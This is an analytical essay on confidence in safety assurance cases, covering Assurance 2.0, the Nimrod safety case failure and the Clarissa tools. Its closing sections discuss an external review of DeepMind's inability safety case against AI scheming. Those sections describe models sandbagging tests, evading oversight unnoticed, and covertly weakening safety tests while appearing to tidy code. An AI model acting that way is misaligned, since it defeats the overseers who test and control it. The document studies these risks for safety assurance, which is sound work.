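Without rounding at each level, the last two products are 0.53 and 0.08. The CERN case has 70 items of evidence, so the product rule would give it a score of about 0.49 even if every item deserved 99% confidence and there were no other doubts.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that a shorter argument is not necessarily better, because a larger argument is rarely just a smaller one with more items of the same quality. People add steps so that they can use better evidence and stronger justifications, as with the low-level requirements in DO-178C. The truck company could raise its score by deleting a doubtful claim, but if the claim was necessary, the step above it would no longer be sound.

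The low scores also seem to conflict with the safety record of modern aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an aircraft's control system repeats its calculations many times a second, so a fault that appears very rarely affects only a few cycles, and later ones correct the result. Voting among redundant units, meant for major failures, can also hide small ones. The aircraft may therefore be safe even if an item at the bottom of the argument is wrong. The 0.07 is closer to the chance that everything in the argument is right than to the chance that the aircraft is safe.

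For these reasons Bloomfield and Rushby don't trust the absolute values. They doubt that the two rules will often produce a figure above 90%, and expect people to reach that level of confidence by an overall judgment instead. This matters for the truck, because the predictions from its 10,000 hours of testing relied on 95% prior confidence that the software had no critical faults.

### When the doubts are related

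The company tested all three subclaims about the brakes on the same rig, so a fault in the rig could make several of them wrong at once. If each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all four are true depends on how their doubts overlap:

| How the doubts are related | Chance that all four claims are true |
|---|---|
| No two claims are ever false together | 80% |
| The doubts are independent | 81% |
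| All four claims are false in exactly the same circumstances | 95% |

When every part must hold, shared doubts make the joint confidence higher than the product of the confidences in each part. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an operating system keeps programs from interfering with one another's memory and timing, and both protections depend on the same core software. If confidence in each protection is 95%, the product is about 90%, but the chance that both work could be as high as 95%. The drawback is that a failure in the core software would disable both protections at once.

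The sum-of-doubts rule gives a safe lower limit on confidence in the whole, but the upper limit is the confidence in the weakest claim, not the product. For the four claims about the brakes, the true figure could therefore be anything from 80% to 95%. In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that any good estimate should lie between the results of the two rules, but this is wrong as a general claim. For the brakes, it would allow only values between 80% and 81%.

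Bloomfield and Rushby's own 2025 report contains a counterexample with three claims, whose confidences are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The two rules give 0.55 and 0.61, but the joint confidence is 0.76 when the claims build on one another, so that each is more likely if the earlier ones are true. By then they had stopped recommending either rule for general use, because both give low values for the top claim and depend little on how the argument works.

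### Two reviews of the same code

Related doubts have the opposite effect when several reviews support one claim. Suppose the truck's software had a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw before the reviews. Two engineers then review it independently. Each misses such a flaw one time in ten, and neither ever reports a flaw that isn't there.

| What the second reviewer misses | Chance that both miss a flaw | Chance of a flaw after two clean reviews |
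|---|---|---|
| Flaws unrelated to those the first misses | 1% | 0.25% |
| Half of the flaws the first misses | 5% | 1.2% |
| Exactly the flaws the first misses | 10% | 2.4% |

In the last row, the second review adds nothing, since one clean review would also have left a 2.4% chance of a flaw. If the company assumed that the blind spots were unrelated, it would understate the remaining risk by a factor of almost ten. Even if the engineers never speak, they could have the same blind spots because they used the same checklist or the same faulty requirements, so whoever combines their reports needs to know what each engineer relied on.

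Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method uses a third rule for such cases, the product of doubts. If testing leaves a 5% doubt about a claim and static analysis leaves 10%, the two together leave 0.5%, provided the doubts are independent, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their confidence in the side-claim that testing and static analysis are different enough. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%.

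This result is lower than the 95% the company had from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby take it to show that a second method adds little when the side-claim is weak, but static analysis can't have made the tests worse. If the only doubt is whether the methods are independent, the company still has its 95% when they aren't, and the calculation should be

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

Some relationships are too complicated for a simple rule. For example, programmers write the software from a specification, and testers use the same specification to decide which results are correct. If the specification is wrong, the software and the expected results may be wrong in the same way, and the tests will pass. Bloomfield and Rushby model this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts depend on which, with probabilities attached. In their made-up example, incorrect software passes its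 tests 33% of the time. If the company first requires strong evidence that the specification is testable, the figure falls to 13%. They say the numbers are unrealistic, but that varying them shows people which relationships matter.

### When to take an average

The 2025 method chooses a formula according to why a step has several subclaims. When they cover separate situations, it takes a weighted average. Suppose 60% of the truck's trips are on dry roads, 30% on wet roads and 10% on ice, and the company is 90%, 95% and 80% confident that the brakes will work in those conditions. Its confidence that they will work on the next trip is

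0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same numbers for an argument about hazards, where the average is easier to misuse. The average is correct if exactly one of the situations will matter and each confidence applies only to its own situation. But a company that claims its truck is safe on every kind of road needs the chance that the brakes work in all three conditions. The average doesn't give that chance, which can't be higher than the 80% for ice.

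### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Averaging also caused some of the failures Graydon and Holloway found in earlier methods. Researchers usually supported a proposed method with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway collected 12 methods from 15 papers, tried to reproduce the examples, and then changed them to see whether the answers remained plausible. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, to avoid being accused of misusing the methods.

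Of the 12 methods, five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, which tracks uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and one uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of them. Bloomfield and Rushby overstate this result when they say all 12. Two of the other three papers had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the example in the third gave them no basis for a plausible variation.

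In six of the nine methods, good evidence in one place could hide bad or missing evidence elsewhere. For example, one method averaged the support across an argument's 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence about one hazard with strong evidence that engineers had not eliminated it. Support for the claim that all the hazards were under control fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the method still accepted the argument.

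They then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that support fell to 0.079, but they seem to have mistakenly divided the total for three hazards by 21. Dividing by three gives about 0.56. That is still a large change for relabelling alone to cause, but the method would probably have accepted the argument anyway.

In another example, Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence placed in a side-claim that a list of hazards was complete. Raising it from 85% to 99.9% increased confidence that the system was safe from 89.5% to 90.0%, and lowering it to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only to 86.4%. A third method scored a hazard log partly on whether the checker was independent and partly on whether there was information about the staff's competence, so the log could have scored very high even if that information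 showed that the two engineers involved had a history of incompetence.

Researchers had tested only two of the methods on people. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed short arguments on a five-point scale. The method's answers differed from theirs by about one point, roughly as much as a student's own answers varied when they repeated an assessment. But the experimenters seem to have used the same student answers to adjust the method and to test it. For the other method, researchers surveyed the opinions of 21 safety experts and did not measure accuracy. Thirteen experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and the rest were neutral.

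Graydon and Holloway want evidence that different assessors get similar results from the same argument, that different acceptable arguments for one system score about the same, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. They don't claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples use arguments that a reviewer following their method would reject as unsound before scoring them. These include a claim whose evidence counts against it and a hazard list that deserves 0.1% confidence. For the less extreme hazard lists, their method multiplies confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim. If confidence in the subclaims is 90%, the results are 76.5% for the 85% list and 89.9% for the 99.9% list, which are much more sensible.

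The reply works well for extreme cases, but less well for a claim that reviewers accept with some hesitation. Suppose 19 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 70%. The average is about 94%, but the chance that all 20 are true is at most 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to draw attention to weak subclaims, but a reader who saw only the average wouldn't notice the 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby also don't report any experiment of the kind Graydon and Holloway asked for.

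Graydon and Holloway complained, too, that few of the methods explain how to use the final number in a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest one way:

total risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong),

where P is confidence in the argument. Suppose P is 80%, and the chance of brake failure per trip is one in a million if the argument is right and one in 10,000 if it is wrong. The total is about 21 in a million, and 96% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The company would gain more from checking the argument, or from limiting the damage if it is wrong, than from making the brakes slightly better on paper.

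In a revised version of the report, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) still recommend the calculation as an additional tool, with soundness and the search for defeaters as the main tests.

### Scoring part of an AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the two older rules on part of a safety case for an advanced AI system. The claim was that if the system made a new type of cyberattack possible, the developer would detect this and take the system offline within seven days. It had three subclaims:

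- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

Each of the three subclaims had evidence and a side-claim, and the step that joined them had another side-claim, making seven inputs. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed 60%, 90% and 80% confidence from the three items of evidence, and assigned values to the side-claims too. The product rule gave about 0.2 for the seven-day claim. The sum-of-doubts rule gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0.

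They then calculated that 95% confidence in the claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven inputs, by either rule. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard, especially for predictions about the future. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% confident of detecting attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A complete safety case would have many more inputs, and 95% might not be enough for the most serious harms.

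We can learn little about any real AI system from the 0.2, since the inputs were illustrative. Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example and said the product was exact, because each subclaim is already conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. But the product is the chance that all three stages meet their own deadlines. If detection took two days and the update only three, the developer could still finish within seven, so confidence in the main claim should be somewhat higher.

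Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method can justify the very high confidence that catastrophic risks would require. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help, though this depends on the arguments not sharing blind spots. They still recommend techniques like those of Assurance 2.0, because trying to estimate confidence can improve a safety case even if nobody trusts the final number. They also want common guidelines for assessing confidence, and they want people outside the company to look for defeaters.

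To make the inputs less dependent on one person's opinion, they propose having language models estimate them using a version of the Delphi method, which normally relies on a panel of human experts. They argue that this would be easier to reproduce than human judgment and possibly more transparent. But repeatable estimates aren't necessarily accurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable. Models with similar training may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence.

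## Whether anyone still understands the whole case

Suppose the truck's electronics reviewer knows that the processors can overheat on a long descent, but accepts this because the software is supposed to warn the driver in time. The testing reviewer leaves overheating out of his tests because he expects the electronics to keep the processors cool. Both reviewers are competent and write down their assumptions, but nobody has tested the warning or compared the two reports.

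The hardest objection for supporters of delegation to answer is that every part of an assurance case may have a good reviewer while nobody, including the manager who approves the truck, can explain how the parts together show that it is safe. Combining the reviewers' confidence wouldn't reveal this problem, because each reviewer may honestly be 95% confident in their own part.

### The Nimrod safety case

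On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official investigation and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Fuel probably overflowed while the Nimrod was refuelling in flight, and a hot-air duct ignited it. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the executive summary, traces the design flaws to three changes. Engineers fitted the original duct in about 1969, added another hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. As with Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks, a reviewer who looked only at the refuelling equipment could have missed the danger.

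The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a ministry project team carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the Nimrod Review in *Normalisation of Deviance*, published in the London Review of Books.

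BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the duct, was in both. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The project team later assessed the outstanding risks itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

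In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought people should have taken this as a warning. But many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway", and treated the safety case as paperwork.

The companies' first responses to the Review were brief. BAE Systems said the cause of the crash "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the report.

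### Was the safety case too long?

Some of these failures might not have happened with a shorter document, but most had more to do with how the organisations divided the work:

| What went wrong | Would a shorter document have helped? |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems did not disclose how many hazards were unfinished | Partly: they would have been harder to hide, but the company withheld the information deliberately |
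| The project team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully | Perhaps |
| QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports | Probably not |
| QinetiQ never clarified what its role was | No |
| The project team left the task to a fairly junior person without enough supervision | No |
| The people who operated the aircraft had too little involvement in BAE Systems' work | No |
| The project team classified the duct fire as tolerable | No: it had identified the hazard and misjudged it |

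Length was a problem in other military safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of their common faults, which begins with "bureaucratic length". He recommended shorter, more focused cases and wanted the ministry to bring the work back in-house.

The people responsible also lacked time and supervision. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, Haddon-Cave describes a logistics organisation that had to cut costs by 20% during repeated reorganisations. The project team's leader said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of senior oversight above him. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called the deeper causes of the accident organisational and managerial.

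The Nimrod safety case is strong evidence that when several organisations share a review, each may approve the work because it assumes another has checked it. Delegation creates more opportunities for that mistake, however short the main argument is. But Nimrod did not test the use of theories or Assurance 2.0. The ministry divided the work between organisations, not between specialist subjects, and much of the reviewing was poor, so the case doesn't show that good separate reviews produce a bad decision.

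### Four safeguards

In reply to the worry that nobody understands the whole case, Bloomfield and Rushby say that theories make the main argument short enough to read and that a list of the theories summarises it. Evaluators also examine chosen parts closely and write a "sentencing statement" that records what they understood and decided. These safeguards would probably have affected the Nimrod case differently from one another.

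A short main argument for the Nimrod would have needed a side-claim that every hazard had been dealt with. Anyone trying to support it would have found the ones that were still open. The list of theories would have been less useful, because an entry such as "hazard analysis, applied to the Nimrod" looks the same whether or not anyone finished the analysis.

Close examination would almost certainly have revealed the unfinished work. If 40% of hazards are open, an evaluator who picks five at random has a chance of

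1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

of finding at least one that is open. With ten hazards, the chance is over 99%. But now suppose there are 100 hazards and the engineers have dealt properly with all except one. Ten random checks have only a 10% chance of finding it. Spot checks are therefore a good way to detect careless work, but a poor way to find a single gap in careful work, such as the untested overheating warning. An evaluator can improve the odds by choosing places where two subjects meet, if she knows enough about both to recognise them.

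British engineers say that they "sentence" a risk when they decide what to do about it. A sentencing statement does this for the whole case. For the truck, part of it might read:

> The controller keeps working if any two of its seven processors fail. I am most worried about a power fault that disables three or more. I accept this risk because the truck has a separate emergency brake that needs no software, and I have read the test records for it. The results from cold starts are unclear, so I approve the truck only for use above 0°C.

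A signature proves very little, since QinetiQ approved the Nimrod work without reading it. A written verdict would be hard to produce for someone who had not read the reports, and it gives the next reviewer something specific to disagree with. But an evaluator could copy most of it from the company's own summary, or have a language model write it. In their 2023 paper on Clarissa, the software tools for Assurance 2.0, Varadarajan and colleagues listed a dashboard to support these verdicts as future work.

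### How Clarissa builds an argument

Clarissa can also generate parts of an assurance case automatically. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, list five inputs for its "synthesis assistant":

- a top claim in a formal notation
- a description of the system, its parts and its documents
- a library of theories
- possible defeaters
- the available evidence

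Suppose the claim is that static analysis found no memory leaks in the truck's code. The library has a theory of static analysis whose conclusion has this form. The software instantiates the theory for the truck, attaches the evidence, and inserts the defeaters that the theory's authors anticipated, so that somebody has to answer them. It then produces a diagram and a written summary.

Varadarajan and colleagues tried the tools on a simulated software update. The new code depended on log4j, a logging library with a known security flaw. The tools repeated the static analysis and found that one of the required properties no longer held. The synthesis assistant then wrote the defeater itself, a short argument against the affected claim.

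### How Clarissa checks an argument

To check an argument, Clarissa translates it into a logic program, a set of facts and rules that a computer can query. The rule for one step in the truck's case might be:

The brakes are safe if they work on demand, they don't come on without a command, they can't be dangerous in any other way, and the defeater is false.

A program called s(CASP) starts with the claim and works down through the rules to check whether the facts support it. It can find a claim true, false or unsupported. If an engineer has raised a doubt, called a defeater, that nobody has investigated, the program can't establish that the defeater is false, so the claim and every claim that depends on it are unsupported.

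This rule would have been useful for the Nimrod. If BAE Systems had recorded each open hazard as a doubt, the top claim would have remained unsupported until somebody dealt with all of them. But Clarissa also lets users accept a doubt as a residual risk. The project team could have accepted H73 this way, and the program could not have detected that this was a bad decision.

The program can also look for contradictions, but only between statements in a form it can compare. People writing a case therefore describe each claim as an object with a property in an environment, for example "brake software", "meets its requirements" and "quarry". *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) returns to the argument that Tim is a safe driver to show why this matters. A friend's testimonial might praise his driving but mention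 a minor accident that the authorities never recorded, which would contradict the claim that he has had no accidents.

The program can detect the contradiction only if somebody enters the accident as a property of Tim. If the author enters only "Tim drives well", the contradiction stays in the text of the testimonial. Language models can extract objects and properties from text, but Murugesan and colleagues describe their current support for this as limited. The same problem affects the two reports on overheating. A program could find the conflict if both reviewers entered the processors' temperature on a long descent, but not if one of them wrote only "normal operating conditions".

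Other checks detect missing items. One rule might require a coverage report for every set of test results. Another might require the argument to use every combination of object, property and environment that its authors have defined. Neither would reveal that the authors had forgotten Tim's car, because the program can only check for objects they have defined.

The team's main published example is the ArduCopter drone. Most of the defeaters the team recorded in it were about weak justifications or missing evidence. Murugesan and colleagues say they also evaluated their approach on industrial cases from aviation and nuclear power. Varadarajan and colleagues expect automation to reduce reviewers' work, but neither of their papers measures how much time it saves or how many more mistakes people find.

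### Documents without understanding

Bloomfield (2026), one of the creators of Assurance 2.0, warns in *Understanding* that automation might lead companies to produce assurance documents faster while fewer people understand the systems they describe. He calls on researchers to judge automation by its effect on people's understanding as well as by the documents it produces.

Bloomfield borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on programming with AI. A programmer who lets AI write her code can have a working program that she doesn't know how to repair. He acknowledges that this evidence comes from programming, not the wider range of work behind critical systems. He also cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it step by step. A reviewer who has read a fluent summary of the truck's brakes may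 wrongly feel that she understands them.

Bloomfield's account of understanding comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. In her view, people who understand a subject can use what they know to reason and act, even if the account they rely on isn't true in every detail. For example, an engineer can understand braking with a model that ignores small variations in the road, provided the model is "true enough" for her purpose. She also needs to know what the model leaves out and when that would matter.

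One of two new documents Bloomfield proposes is an Understanding Basis, a structured argument that the people involved understand enough to make a particular decision. For the truck, it might explain why the brake temperature model is good enough for a 20-minute descent and what evidence would change that judgment. It would also include "designed friction", meaning deliberate pauses and questions that stop reviewers from simply accepting what a tool has written.

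A Personal Understanding Statement extends the sentencing statement to developers as well as decision makers. Each person explains what she understands, what doubts remain and why she thinks her understanding is sufficient. Bloomfield also wants her to mention any unease, even if she can't yet identify a mistake. For example, an engineer who was uneasy about two warm processors, but had no test result to support the concern, could record it in her statement.

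He suggests three ways to test whether reviewers understand a case. Researchers could give them a plausible but faulty argument from a tool, ask them to retell a formal argument as an ordinary story, or take away the automated help and ask them to defend their decision. The last test would be especially informative about a manager who had relied on a summary.

The proposal's weakness is that a company could produce these documents without understanding the case, because a language model that can write an assurance case can also write an Understanding Basis for it. The tests are more promising than the documents because a person has to answer the questions herself. Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary and says the relationship between the Understanding Basis and the assurance case still needs to be worked out.

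### Five objections to automatic synthesis

Bloomfield also lists five defeaters for the claim that automatic synthesis would improve assurance:

- Unreliable language models: they may produce plausible arguments with mistakes that reviewers find hard to detect.
- Too few theories: if nobody has written a theory for a subject, synthesis saves no effort there.
- Opaque theories: it may take as much understanding to check a theory as to review the case itself.
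- Loss of discussion: people who receive a finished argument may no longer challenge one another and discover problems along the way.
- Loss of contact with reality: an argument may be consistent but have little to do with how people use the system.

The first applies only partly to Clarissa. Its synthesis assistant uses logical rules, and a language model is involved mainly when somebody uses one to turn text into formal claims. The shortage of theories is a more immediate limitation. The ArduCopter team used four theories. A mining company might find good theories of fault tolerance and coverage testing, but would probably have to commission one about brakes on quarry roads.

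Opaque theories could remove much of the benefit, even with a large library. In the made-up count for Tim, the dad had less to read only because he could judge the theory of young drivers from four nodes. If he has to understand its statistics first, most of that saving disappears. Pre-certification helps only partly, because he still has to understand the theory's conditions well enough to check them.

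There is some evidence that discussion is valuable. The engineers who wrote the CERN case relied on regular meetings to find the connections between its branches. If a tool had generated the branches, the engineers might have had less reason to meet, but they could also have spent the time saved looking for connections. The result would depend on what their managers did with that time, and the Nimrod team's managers were under pressure to cut costs.

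The last objection also applies to the Nimrod, because the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had little involvement in BAE Systems' work. They might have known where fuel tended to leak. A tool can't use their experience unless somebody includes it in the inputs.

Bloomfield still sees possible benefits. He hypothesizes that dividing the case would reduce reviewers' effort. They could concentrate on whether the theories are valid and relevant, since in his words "the rest is knitting". Automatic checks could find unused evidence, and engineers could compare arguments if a tool generated several for the same claim.

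### How good are reviewers?

Very little research measures how well people review assurance cases in any format. The CERN case is one of the better examples, but no second group reviewed it in a different layout, and nobody knew how many problems it contained. The six that the senior experts added could have been most of the remaining problems or a small fraction of them.

The evidence on language models as reviewers is also limited. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested several models on review tasks and reports fairly good results, but concludes that people still need to refine the models' reviews. Newer models may do better, but a model that applies written criteria to a diagram may not identify that a beam-monitoring system can process energy incorrectly. Bloomfield also cites a 2025 NASA critique of researchers for not properly justifying the use of language models in assurance cases.

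Even a very good automated reviewer would resolve only part of the objection. If it found the conflict between the two reports on overheating, the truck would be safer, but the manager would still need to understand the conflict to decide whether to redesign the warning, test it or keep the truck off long descents.

### An experiment that could settle it

To compare the approaches fairly, researchers would need to present the same system and evidence in three forms: a single argument, modules that follow the system's parts, and a main argument with separate theories. They would plant the same mistakes in each and randomly assign teams of reviewers to the versions. Every team would have the same mix of specialists and the same total hours. Otherwise the teams with separate theories might do better only because more people had worked on the case.

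The mistakes should be of several kinds:

| Planted mistake | Example for the truck | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Within one subject | The formula for the number of tests is wrong | Whether specialists find mistakes in their own field |
| In the use of a theory | The results come from an earlier version of the software | Whether the main argument checks a theory's conditions |
| Between two subjects | Each reviewer expects the other to deal with overheating | Whether anyone understands how the parts fit together |
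| Missing from everything | No document mentions braking with a flat battery | Whether reviewers think beyond what they have received |

The researchers would record which mistakes each team found, how many false alarms it raised, how long it took and whether it made the right decision about the truck. Each team's decision maker would then explain the decision without notes and predict the effect of a change, such as a heavier load. This would show which of the teams that found mistakes also had a decision maker who understood the case.

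In a second round, the teams would review another vehicle that uses the same theories. Supporters of delegation expect most of the savings to come in this round, so a single round would be unfair to them. Some teams could also use Clarissa or a language model in the first round but not the second, to test whether they had accumulated epistemic debt.

The experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose half the teams find a particular mistake in one format and 70% find it in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 90 teams for each format, or 270 for all three. If each case contained several mistakes, they would need fewer teams, but the number wouldn't fall in proportion to the number of mistakes, because a careful team is likely to find more mistakes of every kind.

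A smaller study could still be useful if the differences were large. If the teams with separate theories found more mistakes within subjects but fewer between them, a company could keep the theories and assign one engineer to check the assumptions in all the reports for conflicts. If those teams missed more mistakes of both kinds, or their decision makers couldn't explain why the truck was safe, the company would do better to put more of the reasoning back into the main argument, even if that argument then took longer to read.

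## A trial on a frontier AI safety case

In April 2026, six people published a much smaller trial, in which they used Assurance 2.0 to review a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google DeepMind language model. The trial had no comparison group, but unlike the truck, the system and its safety case were both real.

The safety case is about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. For example, a scheming model that writes software for Google might weaken the company's safety tests while appearing to tidy up the code.

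### DeepMind's argument

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They avoided the hard problem of proving that the model has the goals its developers want. Instead, they argued that it lacks the abilities it would need to do serious damage. In outline, the argument is:

- Top claim: the model could not cause severe harm in this deployment, even if it had the wrong goals.
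  - What harm requires: to cause severe harm, the model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness. Evidence: published research and an analysis of possible threats.
  - What the model lacks: it doesn't have that level of stealth, or it doesn't have enough situational awareness. Evidence: five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, and its ability to use that knowledge and look for more.

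Write H for severe harm, T for stealth and A for situational awareness. The argument is then

H → (T ∧ A), and ¬T ∨ ¬A; therefore ¬H,

where ∨ means "or". This is logically valid, and it has an attractive feature, because the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. If reviewers are 90% confident that it lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks awareness, and their doubts are unrelated, they can be 99% confident that it lacks at least one. But the model might have done badly on both sets of tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If sandbagging accounts for all the doubt on both sides, the figure falls back to 90%.

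The stealth requirement comes from a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would have to be about as skilled to succeed. They also listed reasons why this might be wrong, such as that a model can act faster than a person and that a company might save money by watching it less closely. They still expected the case to hold for the near future.

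### Six reviewers, one day a week

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The total was about four person-months, only a little less than it took to write the CERN case. Because Bloomfield was on the team, the review was not an independent test of Assurance 2.0.

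DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

The team began by reading the case separately and writing down their doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's opinion. Then they divided the work. Part of it was modelling the system and the risk pathways, which are the routes by which the AI could cause harm. Two people checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticizing the other's work. Two people assessed the test results. The team also examined the theory behind the argument and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion.

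The paper lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. The reviewers praise the case for being unusually open about its structure and weaknesses, but they criticize DeepMind for neither resolving those ten defeaters nor explaining why it could accept the remaining risk.

### Which system is the case about?

The reviewers could not find a system model in the case. It doesn't specify whether "AI model" means only the language model or also the software around it, so they made their own model of what a company would run, with 11 components:

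| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| People | Whoever sets the task; whoever reviews and approves the work |
| Orchestration | The software that runs the model as an agent; the assembly of its prompts; its memory |
| Inference | The language model itself |
| Control and execution | Permissions; access to tools; safety monitors; logs; incident response |

DeepMind's tests mainly examined the language model, which is only one of the 11 components. The other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. A model that can't work out where it is running may get this information from its prompt, or piece it together over several sessions if it has a memory. The surrounding software can also combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful sequence.

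This is the same kind of gap as on Ariane 501, where engineers established a property under one set of conditions and assumed it still held under another. The missing side-claim might be "no prompt, tool or stored memory gives the model awareness that it lacked in the tests". DeepMind would find that hard to support, but a reviewer who saw it written down would know what evidence to ask for.

The environment was unclear too. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The case also doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

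The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. The model card, which describes the released model, cites the case, but the case could also have been research on what a safety case might look like. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only meant as research, some of their criticisms, such as the lack of a hazard log, are too harsh.

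### The theory nobody had written down

The team had planned to check any theories that the case cited, but the case cited none. It did contain an implicit theory that a misaligned AI needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause harm in the deployment. The reviewers called this Theory 1, and everything DeepMind concludes from the tests depends on it.

They first looked at the support for it. DeepMind described the support for the awareness half as expert consensus and cited two sources. One, a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra, describes a model that deceives its trainers. That does seem to require some awareness, but the essay doesn't establish how much. The other, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also discusses failures that require none, such as a model finding a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

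The stealth half depends on the claim that humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram labels the evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI to employees.

The reviewers then looked for counterexamples and emphasized two in which nobody at the company needed to hide anything. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

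Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and they report no deaths or injuries. By their definition, then, it can't be a counterexample to a claim about severe harm, though it does show how quickly an error can spread. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds the threshold.

Both were accidents, but DeepMind was worried about a model that causes harm on purpose. The CrowdStrike incident disproves the literal claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. It also shows that a single change can pass a company's checks and do enormous damage, but not that a saboteur could have deliberately found such a change and submitted it without arousing suspicion. The engineers had no plan for anyone to discover, whereas a scheming model might reveal its plan in its written reasoning or in failed attempts.

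On the other hand, a saboteur can deliberately look for changes that will pass review, and if one fails, she can say it was a mistake. The accidents suggest she may need less stealth than DeepMind assumed, but they can't show how much less.

Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix, is a better test. In 2008 the French bank lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders took huge unauthorized positions and concealed them with fictitious trades. The loss was well above the threshold, and the trader deliberately deceived his overseers. The reviewers say that this case, too, involved no covert behaviour at the level of the best humans. A defender of DeepMind could reply that anyone who hides positions of that size from a bank must be very good at concealment. This disagreement can't be settled without a definition of "top human-level stealth".

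The comparison with employees has another problem. Suppose one person in 100,000 would sabotage Google if given the chance. Google would have about two such employees, and might see very few attempts even if its oversight were weak. A good historical record would therefore be little evidence of how well the oversight works. Copies of one AI model are much more alike than employees are, so if one copy has the wrong goals, the others probably do too. The reviewers mention this correlation as one of several reasons oversight designed for people may not be enough for AI.

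### DeepMind's side

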